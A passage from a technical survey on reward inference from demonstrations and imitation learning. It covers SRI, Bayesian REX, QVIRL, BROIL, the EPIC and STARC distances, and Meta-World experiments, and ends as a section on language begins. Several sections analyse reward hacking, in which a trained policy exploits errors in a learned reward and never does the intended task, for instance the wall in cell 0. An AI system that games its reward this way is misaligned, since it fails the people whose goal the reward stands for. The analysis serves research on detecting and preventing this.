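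$$\mathbb{E}_R[J_R(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_R[R(s_t)]\Big] = J_{\bar{R}}(\pi)$$

The middle step averages over rewards before averaging over paths. This change of order is valid because returns are bounded. The first and last expressions are equal for every policy, so the same policies maximise both.

In the corridor, walking to cell 8 gives a return of 0.73 if cell 8 is the goal, so its expected return is $0.73 \times 9/13 \approx 0.50$. Walking to cell 2 has an expected return of 0.22. Using the mean reward gives the same two figures.

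The derivation assumes that the true reward doesn't affect which states follow which. The original corridor breaks this assumption, because the episode ends only at the true goal. An agent could walk to cell 8 and, if the episode continued, turn round and walk to cell 2, for an expected return of 0.62. A fixed mean reward can't represent this plan, because it still gives cell 8 a reward of 0.69 after the agent finds out that cell 8 isn't the goal. The figures of 0.50 and 0.22 therefore apply to a corridor where the episode ends at either candidate cell.

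### When the best policy goes to neither goal

The Bayes-optimal policy also depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose the agent is allowed to stand still and the episode runs for a long, fixed time. The reward at each step could be minus the squared distance to the goal, $-(s-g)^2$, or minus the plain distance, $-|s-g|$. The table gives the expected penalty in several cells, and the probability that each one is the goal:

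| Cell | Expected squared distance | Expected distance | Probability of being the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.9 | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 0.69 |

With squared distance, the best policy is to walk to cell 6 and stay there, although cell 6 can't be the goal. An agent in cell 8 might be six cells from the goal, a penalty of 36 per step, while an agent in cell 6 is at most four cells away, a penalty of 16. With plain distance, cell 8 is best because moving there from cell 6 takes the agent two cells closer to the goal with probability 9/13 and two cells further away with probability 4/13. Cell 8 is also best if the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the episode ends at either candidate.

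The training loss is squared error in all three cases. The compromise at cell 6 comes from the squared distance in the reward, and an observer who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would choose it too. "Bayes-optimal" therefore means best on average given the evidence, and a network can be Bayes-optimal without having identified the task. Even with the reward of 1 at the goal, the Bayes-optimal policy goes to the wrong cell in four of the thirteen tasks.

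### What SRI's theorem guarantees

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI approaches Bayes-optimality as the number of training tasks grows, under six assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The state and action spaces are compact, and returns are bounded | States and actions stay within fixed limits, and either $\gamma < 1$ or rewards stop after a fixed number of steps |
| The unknown reward function is continuous | A tiny change of state changes the reward only slightly |
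| The set of network parameters is compact | The weights can't grow without limit |
| The family of networks is equicontinuous | One limit on how abruptly the output can change holds for every network in the family |
| Training reaches the global minimum of the squared error, and the family contains a continuous version of the posterior mean | The network can represent the right answer, and training finds it |
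| Trajectories and rewards come from the true distribution, and the labelled states cover the whole state space | Training matches later use, and no region lacks labels |

Two results then hold with probability 1. First, the largest difference between the predicted reward and the posterior mean, over all states and all trajectories that can occur, shrinks to zero. Second, the expected return of policies that are optimal for the predicted reward approaches the highest that the trajectories allow. The ambiguity remains because the number of trajectories per task stays fixed. The number of labelled states per task can also stay fixed.

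The proof has three steps. The first shows that, with enough tasks, the average training loss is close to the true expected loss for all parameter settings at once. The trained network therefore approaches the minimiser of the true loss, which is the posterior mean. Equicontinuity rules out ever narrower spikes of error between the sampled states. The second step, derived above, shows that the posterior mean is the right reward to maximise.

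The third step turns a small error in the reward into a small loss of return. If the prediction is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state, the return of any policy is wrong by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The learned reward may overrate the chosen policy by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so

$$J_{\bar{R}}(\text{best policy}) - J_{\bar{R}}(\text{chosen policy}) \;\le\; \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

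Schwarzer and colleagues trained their policies with $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the bound $20\delta$. An error of 0.01 in the reward could therefore reduce the return by up to 0.2. The theorem doesn't give the number of tasks needed to reach a particular $\delta$, and ordinary gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

### A success bonus that jumps

Meta-World's pick-place reward jumps when the success bonus is added. The theorem as stated in the main text requires a continuous reward, so it excludes this task. The formal statement in the appendix allows each reward function to have jumps, as long as it is bounded and measurable (a mild technical condition), but still requires the posterior mean to have a continuous version.

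Averaging a reward over the possible goals can smooth out a jump in it. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 5 for leaving an object within 5 cm of its goal on a straight track and, given the trajectories, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere on a 20 cm stretch. An object left in the middle of the stretch has a one-half chance of being close enough to the goal, so the expected bonus is 2.5. The expected bonus falls gradually to 1.25 at either end of the stretch and to 0 another 5 cm out.

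If the trajectories reveal the goal exactly, the posterior mean jumps from 0 to 5 at the edge of the success zone. A continuous network must then be wrong by at least 2.5 somewhere near that edge, however long it trains. So the formal theorem can cover a success bonus when the trajectories are vague, but not when they are perfectly clear. The gestures that Schwarzer and colleagues used come close to the clear case, because the arm reaches straight for the place where the object should go. Training can still work in practice because a policy that leaves the object in the middle of the zone isn't affected by errors at its edge, but the theorem doesn't explain that success.

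The size of the bonus also explains why SRI at first neglected the reward for grasping. An error of 1 on the bonus adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 on grasping.

### Predicting a goal or an action

Supervised goal inference trains the network to output the goal itself, as a list of coordinates $z$:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(\{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}) - z \big\rVert^2$$

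A separate controller then takes the robot to the predicted position. Supervised action inference keeps SRI's two-stage network but replaces the reward of each labelled state with the action $\pi^*(s)$ that a good policy would take there:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g\big(s, f(\{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\})\big) - \pi^*(s) \big\rVert^2$$

These actions don't come from the demonstrator's trajectories, which may be arbitrarily bad. In the Meta-World experiments, they came from scripted controllers that knew the goal.

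Squared error produces an average here too, but an average of goals is much less useful than an average of rewards. For the ten-step recording, goal inference predicts $8 \times 9/13 + 2 \times 4/13 \approx 6.2$ and sends the agent to cell 6, where it never gets a reward if the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. SRI learns from the same evidence with the same loss and sends the agent to cell 8, which is the goal 69% of the time. SRI predicts each cell's reward separately, so its output can peak at both cell 8 and cell 2, whereas goal inference predicts a single coordinate, which squared error pulls between them.

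The problem disappears if the network has one output per cell and the training target is 1 for the goal cell and 0 for the others. Minimizing squared error then gives outputs of 0.69 for cell 8 and 0.31 for cell 2. Schwarzer and colleagues mention this kind of code as a possible target, but it requires a finite list of goals.

Averaging actions can also delay the agent or keep it from reaching any goal. If the agent in the corridor can move at any speed up to one cell per step, the best action in cell 5 is +1 if the goal is cell 8 and −1 if it is cell 2, so the weighted average is $5/13 \approx 0.38$. The agent still reaches cell 8, but it takes more than twice as long. With more goals, it may reach none of them. Suppose a robot arm has three equally likely goals at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the best action is always to move at full speed towards the goal. The three actions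 cancel out at the centre, so the arm drifts there and stops.

When the trajectories identify the goal, there are no competing goals to average, and goal and action inference did better than SRI on some reach tasks of this kind. The instruction "Go to cell 8" would also identify the goal, so any of the three targets would be safe to use. But if the instruction were "Go to the end of the corridor" and both ends were equally likely, a network trained to predict the goal's position would predict cell 5, halfway between them.

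### Keeping several goals in the output

The posterior mean doesn't show how uncertain the reward is. A prediction of 0.69 could mean that the reward is certain to be 0.69, or that it has a 69% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. Someone deciding whether to ask for another recording needs to know which of these is true.

One remedy is a *mixture output*. Instead of a single goal, the network produces $K$ candidate goals $\mu_k$ with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and training minimises

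$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \sigma^2)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with a fixed, small width $\sigma$. With $K = 2$, the loss for the ten-step recording is lowest when one candidate is near cell 8 with a weight of 9/13 and the other is near cell 2 with a weight of 4/13. REMORA's separate probabilities for different levels of progress avoid a misleading average in a similar way.

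A mixture of $K$ candidate goals needs the same training data as goal inference and no behaviour model. However, somebody has to choose $K$, and if three goals are likely and $K$ is 2, one candidate has to cover two of them. Training can also get stuck with both candidates in the same place. SRI and its two variants each output a single answer, so Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments don't show how well a mixture would work.

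### Sampling rewards from the posterior

Another approach is to draw many complete reward functions from the posterior. Standard Bayesian IRL proposes a reward and keeps or rejects it based on how well it explains the demonstrations. Each proposal requires solving for the best policy. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that solving for the best policy once took more than ten hours on a graphics processor for an Atari game.

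Bayesian REX draws 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes on a laptop. It scores each proposed reward by how well it explains a ranking of the demonstrations, using the same formula as T-REX, so it never has to solve for a policy. It also trains most of the reward network in advance and then freezes it. The reward becomes $w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of learned features, and only the weights $w$ vary between samples. Bayesian REX can therefore add up the features of each demonstration once and reuse the sums to score every proposal.

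Bayesian REX requires someone to rank the demonstrations. In small grid environments, it always beat standard Bayesian IRL when the demonstrations were suboptimal and ranked. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, standard Bayesian IRL was clearly better. Bayesian REX's samples also omit uncertainty about the frozen features.

Bayesian REX still trains its policies on a single reward. In five Atari games, the posterior mean gave better scores than the most probable reward in three, most clearly in the racing game Enduro (488 against 135). The differences in the other two were small, at most about 7%. The samples serve mainly to check a finished policy. Brown and colleagues calculate its return under every sampled reward and report the mean and the 5th percentile:

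| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, so even a tiny positive reward per step adds up to a high return. The posterior mean is therefore higher for doing nothing than for playing well, but the 5th percentile shows the risk. In Breakout, the 5th percentile misleadingly makes the best policy look much riskier than doing nothing. The best policy hit bricks that no demonstration had reached, and some samples scored this as good and others as bad. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of each Breakout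 policy, ranking the best policy's above the demonstrations and the do-nothing policy's below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the best policy and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

### Approximating the posterior

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with a simpler distribution whose parameters a network learns. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called QVIRL that learns a normal distribution over the optimal returns $Q^*(s,a)$. The rewards then follow in one step:

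$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Computing rewards from returns takes little computation, while computing returns from rewards requires solving the whole environment. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image alone.

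QVIRL needs no rankings, but it assumes Boltzmann demonstrators, and the grid demonstrations did come from such demonstrators. A normal distribution has only one peak, so one with the right mean and variance for the reward in cell 8 would be centred on 0.69, a value that the reward never takes. QVIRL also can't represent the opposition between the two moves from cell 5. If a step right has a high return, a step left must have a lower one, but QVIRL calculates correlations with a formula that never gives a negative value.

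*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to combine demonstrations with comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind of feedback needs its own formula for how people produce it. For example, the formula for stops makes a stop more likely as the agent's recent mistakes accumulate. MAVRL draws the reward of each state and action separately, so a sample for the corridor could put a high reward in both candidate cells or in neither.

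*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) samples rewards by taking gradient steps with added noise. This explores a complicated posterior more efficiently than proposals that ignore the gradient, but it still needs a model of how the agents choose. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is closer to SRI in that one network takes a set of examples and outputs a distribution. But its examples are labelled comparisons, and its output distribution describes how likely one answer is to be preferred to another.

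### Guarding against the bad cases

Once the observer has a posterior, it can also choose a policy more cautiously. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL, which maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[J_R(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[J_R(\pi)]$$

The second term, the *conditional value at risk*, is the policy's average return over the worst cases. With $\alpha = 0.95$, these are the 5% of the posterior under which the policy does worst. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the policy for the mean reward, and lower values give more weight to the worst cases.

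Caution makes sense when a wrong guess does damage. In one example from the BROIL paper, a demonstrator crosses a grid using only white cells, and the agent must then find its way from a corner the demonstrator never visited. The shortest route crosses red cells, whose reward is unknown. The policy for the mean reward takes this route. A version of BROIL that measures returns relative to the demonstrator's avoids the red cells entirely at $\lambda = 0$. A version that uses plain returns still crosses one red cell, because the white cells on the longer route might also have negative rewards.

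In the corridor, caution makes the agent less likely to reach the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and the episode ends at either candidate cell. Always walking to cell 8 gives a return of 0 if the goal is cell 2. With $\lambda = 0$, BROIL would instead choose between the two cells by a coin toss, because that gives an expected return of 0.36 whichever is the goal. The agent would then succeed half the time instead of 69% of the time. BROIL uses the coin toss whenever $\lambda$ is below $13/18 \approx 0.72$ and always walks to cell 8 when it is above.

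Bajgar and colleagues measured how much caution reduces return in their random grids. They used ValueWalk, a slower method that samples from the true posterior, as the reference. The cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward.

| Policy | True return | Mean return over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
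|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With QVIRL, caution reduced the mean return by 16% and barely changed the worst cases, which suggests that QVIRL's approximation is least accurate where a cautious policy needs it most. The last row shows how far the best policy given the evidence can be from the truly optimal policy, which looks poor under the posterior because it enters states that the demonstrations never covered.

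BROIL also needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. It can handle thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but not a robot arm with continuous positions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes both requirements by improving the policy gradually through trial and error. Both methods still take the posterior as an input, and they protect only against rewards to which it gives enough probability. An observer who wrongly believes that the demonstrator steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 gives cell 2 a probability of about 0.01 after the ten-step recording. With $\alpha = 0.95$, even the most cautious setting of BROIL would send this observer's agent straight to cell 8, although the chance that cell 8 is the wrong goal is 4/13.

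## Testing the inferred reward by training a policy on it

A reward network can be almost right about every state and still be useless for training a policy. Suppose the goal is cell 8, and a network correctly predicts a reward of 1 there and 0 in every other cell except cell 0, where it predicts 0.13 instead of 0. Its mean squared error over the eleven cells is about 0.0015, compared with 0.09 for a network that always predicts 0. An agent can press against the wall in cell 0 and collect 0.13 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking there from cell 5 and staying has a predicted return of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for walking to cell 8. A policy trained on this reward therefore goes to cell 0 and never reaches the goal, though it would go to cell 8 if the error were 0.12. Going to cell 0 is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores highly on a learned reward without doing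 the intended task.

The usual test of a prediction averages the error over a sample of states. But training a policy on the predictions steers it towards the states with the highest ones, which are often too high. If 1,000 states with a true reward of zero have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error is close to zero, but the state with the highest prediction is typically overrated by about 0.32. SRI's optimality theorem avoids this problem by bounding the largest error in any state, but with limited data a low training loss shows only that the average error is small.

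Predicting the demonstrator's behaviour is not a reliable test either. Shah and colleagues inferred rewards from simulated demonstrators on their grids, moved the walls, and checked how well each method's planner and inferred reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions. They also planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned. The results for an optimal demonstrator were:

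| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Planner learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted actions most accurately earned almost no reward, while the least accurate method earned almost all the available reward. The exact planner's low accuracy is partly harmless because several actions are often equally good. In the last row, the planner isn't constrained to behave sensibly, so it can compensate for a wrong reward. This method earned 2.6% with all twelve kinds of demonstrator, so the rewards it inferred probably depended very little on what the demonstrators did.

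### Measuring the true return

The most direct test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure its return under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can mislead in both directions. For example, a correct reward can look bad because the training algorithm failed to find a good policy. Schwarzer and colleagues had this problem with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TQC. PPO learned slowly on the reach task and TQC often failed on pick-place, so they used TQC for reach and PPO for pick-place. They also trained policies on the true reward with the same algorithms, which shows how much of a shortfall in return comes from the inferred reward rather than the training algorithm.

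A wrong reward can also pass this test. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy trained on the same reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

Training a new policy in a changed environment can expose such errors, as Fu, Luo and Levine did in their 2018 paper on AIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method. But this only covers the changes someone thinks to try. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the robot's dynamics fixed, so their experiments don't show whether SRI's rewards would still work if the dynamics changed.

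### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the learned reward with the true reward directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the optimal policy. Their measure, EPIC, ignores both changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

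$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a randomly drawn state, action and next state. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises the term $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The effect of changing the potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it to a distance:

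$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. In the three-state example, suppose the true rewards for entering A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. If all transitions count equally, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. Because the distance is above 0, EPIC detects the error even while A is reachable and the trained policy looks perfect.

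Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return the learned reward can cost, even when the transition probabilities change:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$R$ is the true reward, and $K$ is large if the optimal policies for the two rewards often make transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution. In the corridor, if the chosen distribution weights every combination of cell, action and next cell equally, the reward with the error of 0.13 in cell 0 is only about 0.07 from the true reward, yet its policy never reaches the goal. That policy eventually repeats one of the 242 combinations forever, so $K$ is 242 and the bound is in the hundreds. No policy can lose more than 0.73, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

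*STARC* (2023) introduced a distance between rewards that takes the environment's transition probabilities into account. As Skalse and Abate describe it, the method considers every reward that differs from the given one only by potential shaping or by how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, then picks the smallest and scales it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between the scaled rewards this produces. Skalse and Abate used it in their study of misspecified behaviour models, where a distance of 0 meant that two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

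EPIC can give a large distance because of transitions that never happen. STARC ignores those transitions, which is a drawback if they might become possible later. In the corridor with the two buttons, for example, a reward for moves and a reward for button presses had the same values until somebody swapped the wires. The STARC distance between them would be 0 in the original corridor, although only one of them was safe to reuse after the swap.

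Both measures need the true reward, which nobody has for a new task. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways, since models that agree are more likely to be right. But agreement is weak evidence if the models share an assumption. For example, observers who all assume that people walk towards their goals will make the same mistake about someone who walks the wrong way.

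### Robot arms that learn from bad demonstrations

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI by training policies and measuring their true performance in Meta-World's reach and pick-place tasks. They used four main kinds of demonstration, and a fifth that combined gestures with noise:

| Demonstration | What the gripper does | Trajectories per task |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Heads for the goal for 150 steps, but at each step heads for a random place instead with a set probability | 100 |
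| Offset | Heads straight for a place displaced from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image | 1 |
| Circling | Starts at a random place and spends 250 steps drawing a circle around the goal's mirror image | 10 |
| Gesture | Reaches towards the place where the object should go, without touching the object | 100 |

Their measure, goal proximity, is 1 minus the remaining distance to the goal as a share of the starting distance, averaged over every step. It is 0 if nothing moves, and it is negative if the distance grows. Even a perfect policy scores below 1 because getting to the goal takes time. The measure follows the gripper in reach and the object in pick-place. Schwarzer and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times with newly sampled data. The average results with the full training set were:

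| Method | Reach, circling | Pick-place, circling | Pick-place, gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SRI | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Goal inference | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Action inference | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | −1.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GAIL | −1.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The arm learned to pick up the object and carry it most of the way to the right place using rewards that SRI inferred from gestures alone, although no demonstration showed the object moving. This is the clearest evidence that SRI can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task.

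The runs averaged 0.82, but they varied too widely for us to conclude that a typical run stopped slightly short of the goal. The standard error was 0.051, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 across runs, compared with 0.06 for the true reward. These figures are consistent with about 27 of the 30 runs doing as well as with the true reward and the other three making no progress, although other patterns are possible.

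The comparison with the last three methods is much less informative. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its trajectories from the demonstrations, and AIRL is similar but also recovers a reward. All three learned from a single task and had no known-reward data. A perfect copy of a gesture never touches the object, so it scores about 0. Perfect copies of the circling demonstrations go to the wrong side of the table, which explains why scores on reach can be negative. Schwarzer and colleagues include these methods to show what happens when a method assumes near-optimal demonstrations. They add that Meta-World may violate some of the methods' other assumptions, such as GAIL's assumption that tasks never end.

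Goal and action inference are fairer comparisons because they learned from the same training tasks as SRI. With gestures, SRI leads them by about 0.03, which is smaller than the lead's standard error. The lead may also have little to do with inference, because the measure penalises slow arrival and a policy trained on SRI's reward can learn to move faster than either of the other methods. Action inference copies a scripted controller that Schwarzer and colleagues slowed down so that it wouldn't drop the object, and goal inference also relies on a scripted controller.

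On the reach task, goal inference scored slightly higher than the policy trained on the true reward. Training doesn't necessarily find the best policy, so the true-reward policy's score is a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit.

Schwarzer and colleagues also varied the amount of noise and the size of the offset in reach tasks. SRI worked well with very noisy demonstrations, even when it had only one, but did substantially better when the demonstrations were systematically wrong. A network can reverse a consistent mistake, whereas heavy noise leaves several goals possible. An offset that sent the gripper to the same spot on the table for every goal would have been much harder to correct, because the demonstrations would not show where on the table the goal was.

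### How much known-reward data SRI needs

Next, Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, using circling demonstrations. They varied the number of training tasks and the number of labelled states per task. The results for reach were:

| Training tasks | SRI, 100 labels per task | SRI, 1,000 labels | SRI, 10,000 labels | Action inference, 100 labels | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
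| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

For pick-place they were:

| Training tasks | SRI, 100 labels per task | SRI, 1,000 labels | SRI, 10,000 labels | Action inference, 100 labels | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
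| 80 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

On reach, adding tasks helped more than adding labels. Spreading 128,000 labels over 1,280 tasks gave a score of 0.86, while 800,000 labels on 80 tasks gave 0.81. This makes sense because only a new task shows how a demonstrator behaves with a new goal. But each task also needs its own demonstrations, so adding tasks may take more work even if it requires fewer labels.

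The pick-place results for SRI are less certain, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.09 wherever SRI worked reasonably well. The drop from 0.77 to 0.71 with 320 tasks could therefore easily be chance. With 80 tasks, SRI more clearly trailed goal inference, reaching only 0.50 with 10,000 reward labels per task, while goal inference reached 0.76 with one set of three coordinates per task.

Part of this advantage comes from the scripted controller, which is already programmed to pick up an object. With SRI, the policy has to learn from the reward how to approach, grasp and carry it. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the gap to reward hacking. If goal inference puts the goal two centimetres too far to the left, the arm ends up two centimetres off, whereas a slightly wrong reward can change the best policy completely, as in the corridor example.

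The training times also suggest that SRI needs greater accuracy. Schwarzer and colleagues trained SRI for 2,000 passes through the data and the other two methods for 500. They found that any loss of precision from the shorter training was insignificant when no policy could exploit it.

SRI can still be useful, since goal coordinates and correct actions are often unavailable. But predicting the goal is better when a few numbers can describe every possible task and a good controller exists, at least if the demonstrations identify the goal clearly.

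### A second look at the gridworld benchmark

The benchmark of Shah and colleagues includes six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two with hyperbolic discounting, one that is overconfident about where its moves will lead, and one that is underconfident. Each comes in a noise-free version and a noisy version. The next table averages the share of the possible reward over the six versions of each type:

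| Method | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Learned planner, assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Algorithm 1, with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Algorithm 2, without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

The exact planner beats Algorithm 1 only when there is no noise. With noisy demonstrators, it does much worse because it still assumes optimal behaviour. Over all twelve kinds of demonstrator, the exact planner averaged 72% and Algorithm 1 averaged 90%. So a learned planner was already valuable in 2019 when the alternative was an exact planner that made the wrong assumption about the demonstrator.

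Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with the original code for the older methods and added SRI. They used 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for choosing the best version of the network and 1,000 for testing, and repeated everything 30 times. SRI recovered nearly all the possible reward with every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat Algorithm 1 in all twelve cases. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect SRI did better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then search through it for a reward.

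This result suggests that the weak point in 2019 was the learned planner rather than the idea of using known rewards. But the benchmark is much easier than Meta-World in two respects. SRI's network received the demonstrator's complete policy, whereas a real observer sees only a few trajectories. Training also provided the reward of every square, so a policy had no uncovered states to exploit.

### Why the learned rewards failed

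In Meta-World, SRI's failures came mostly from the labelled states. When these states didn't cover every region that a policy might explore, SRI sometimes inferred a reward with a false *local optimum*, a state with a higher predicted reward than its neighbours, where a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck. The wall in cell 0 works the same way for an agent that starts nearby.

Pick-place was especially prone to failure because fitting the success bonus left the network less accurate on the smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object. Schwarzer and colleagues had set the bonus at 5 and then rescaled the total reward to between −3 and 3, so the smaller rewards took up little of the range, and the network lacked the capacity to model everything well. A policy needs those smaller rewards first, because it rarely gets near the bonus until it has learned to grasp.

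Schwarzer and colleagues' remedy is to gradually increase carrying states during training. They don't report a comparison with and without it, so the size of its effect is unclear.

Schwarzer and colleagues suggest discouraging the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward by keeping it close to the labelled states. Ordinary imitation learning can keep the policy close to the demonstrations instead, but here that would keep it on the wrong side of the table, where the demonstrations circle. They also suggest training policies on the learned reward, labelling the states those policies visit, and training the reward again. In the corridor, the first policy would go to cell 0, a label of 0 there would correct the error, and the next policy would walk to cell 8. The labelling has to be done on training tasks, since nobody can label states for a task whose reward is unknown.

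Tuning has the same limitation. Schwarzer and colleagues chose the settings for SRI and for policy training through extensive trial and error. They could check each change against the simulator's true reward, but someone using SRI on a new task could judge a change only by watching the policy's behaviour.

### The same demonstrators in training and testing

Programs generated all the demonstrations, and the robot experiments cover two tasks with one simulated arm. Programs are more consistent than people. A scripted gripper that circles the mirror image of the goal does so for every goal, whereas a person might circle the right spot only some of the time, or point differently when tired.

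More importantly, no experiment changed the kind of demonstrator between training and testing. A network trained on mirrored demonstrations was tested only on mirrored demonstrations. If it were given demonstrations from a competent arm that went straight to the goal, it would probably infer a goal on the opposite side of the table. The experiments therefore show that SRI can learn almost any fixed relationship between behaviour and reward, but not how well it works when that relationship changes. A simple check would be to train on some offset sizes and test on others.

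All the results for SRI come from its developers. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiments. The rerun of the gridworld benchmark is an independent check of the older methods, but not of SRI.

None of these experiments gave a learner an instruction in place of the trajectories. Their results can't be compared directly with those for language-conditioned rewards, which come from different robots and tasks. RoboReward's 80% is the share of attempts in which a real robot opened a drawer, while SRI's 0.82 is an average closeness to the goal in a simulator that supplied the exact positions of the gripper and the object. Comparing instructions with trajectories would require using the same tasks and the same policy training for both.

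## Using language and trajectories together

"Go to cell 8" is an unusually complete instruction. "Put the mug on the shelf", by contrast, doesn't specify which way up the mug should be or how close to the laptop the robot may carry it. Zhang and colleagues point out that language tends to leave out more physical details as tasks get longer and involve more object handling. A demonstration can supply those details, but somebody has to record it, and a different camera angle or robot can make it harder to use.

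People also choose their words to suit the situation. Someone who asks for "the red key" may need one of three red keys and expect the listener to work out which. Words are therefore evidence about a task, just as movements are. The reward models that take an instruction as given don't account for why the speaker chose it.

An instruction and a trajectory can each rule out goals that the other leaves open. In the corridor, an optimal demonstrator's two steps to the right fit a goal at cell 8, 9 or 10. The instruction "Go to the end of the corridor" fits cell 0 or 10, so only cell 10 fits both.

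### Why somebody asks for "the JetBlue flight"

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method for inferring a reward from a speaker's choice of words. In the paper's example, a customer tells a booking assistant which of several flights she wants. The assistant should book that flight and also learn her tastes, so that it can choose for her next time.

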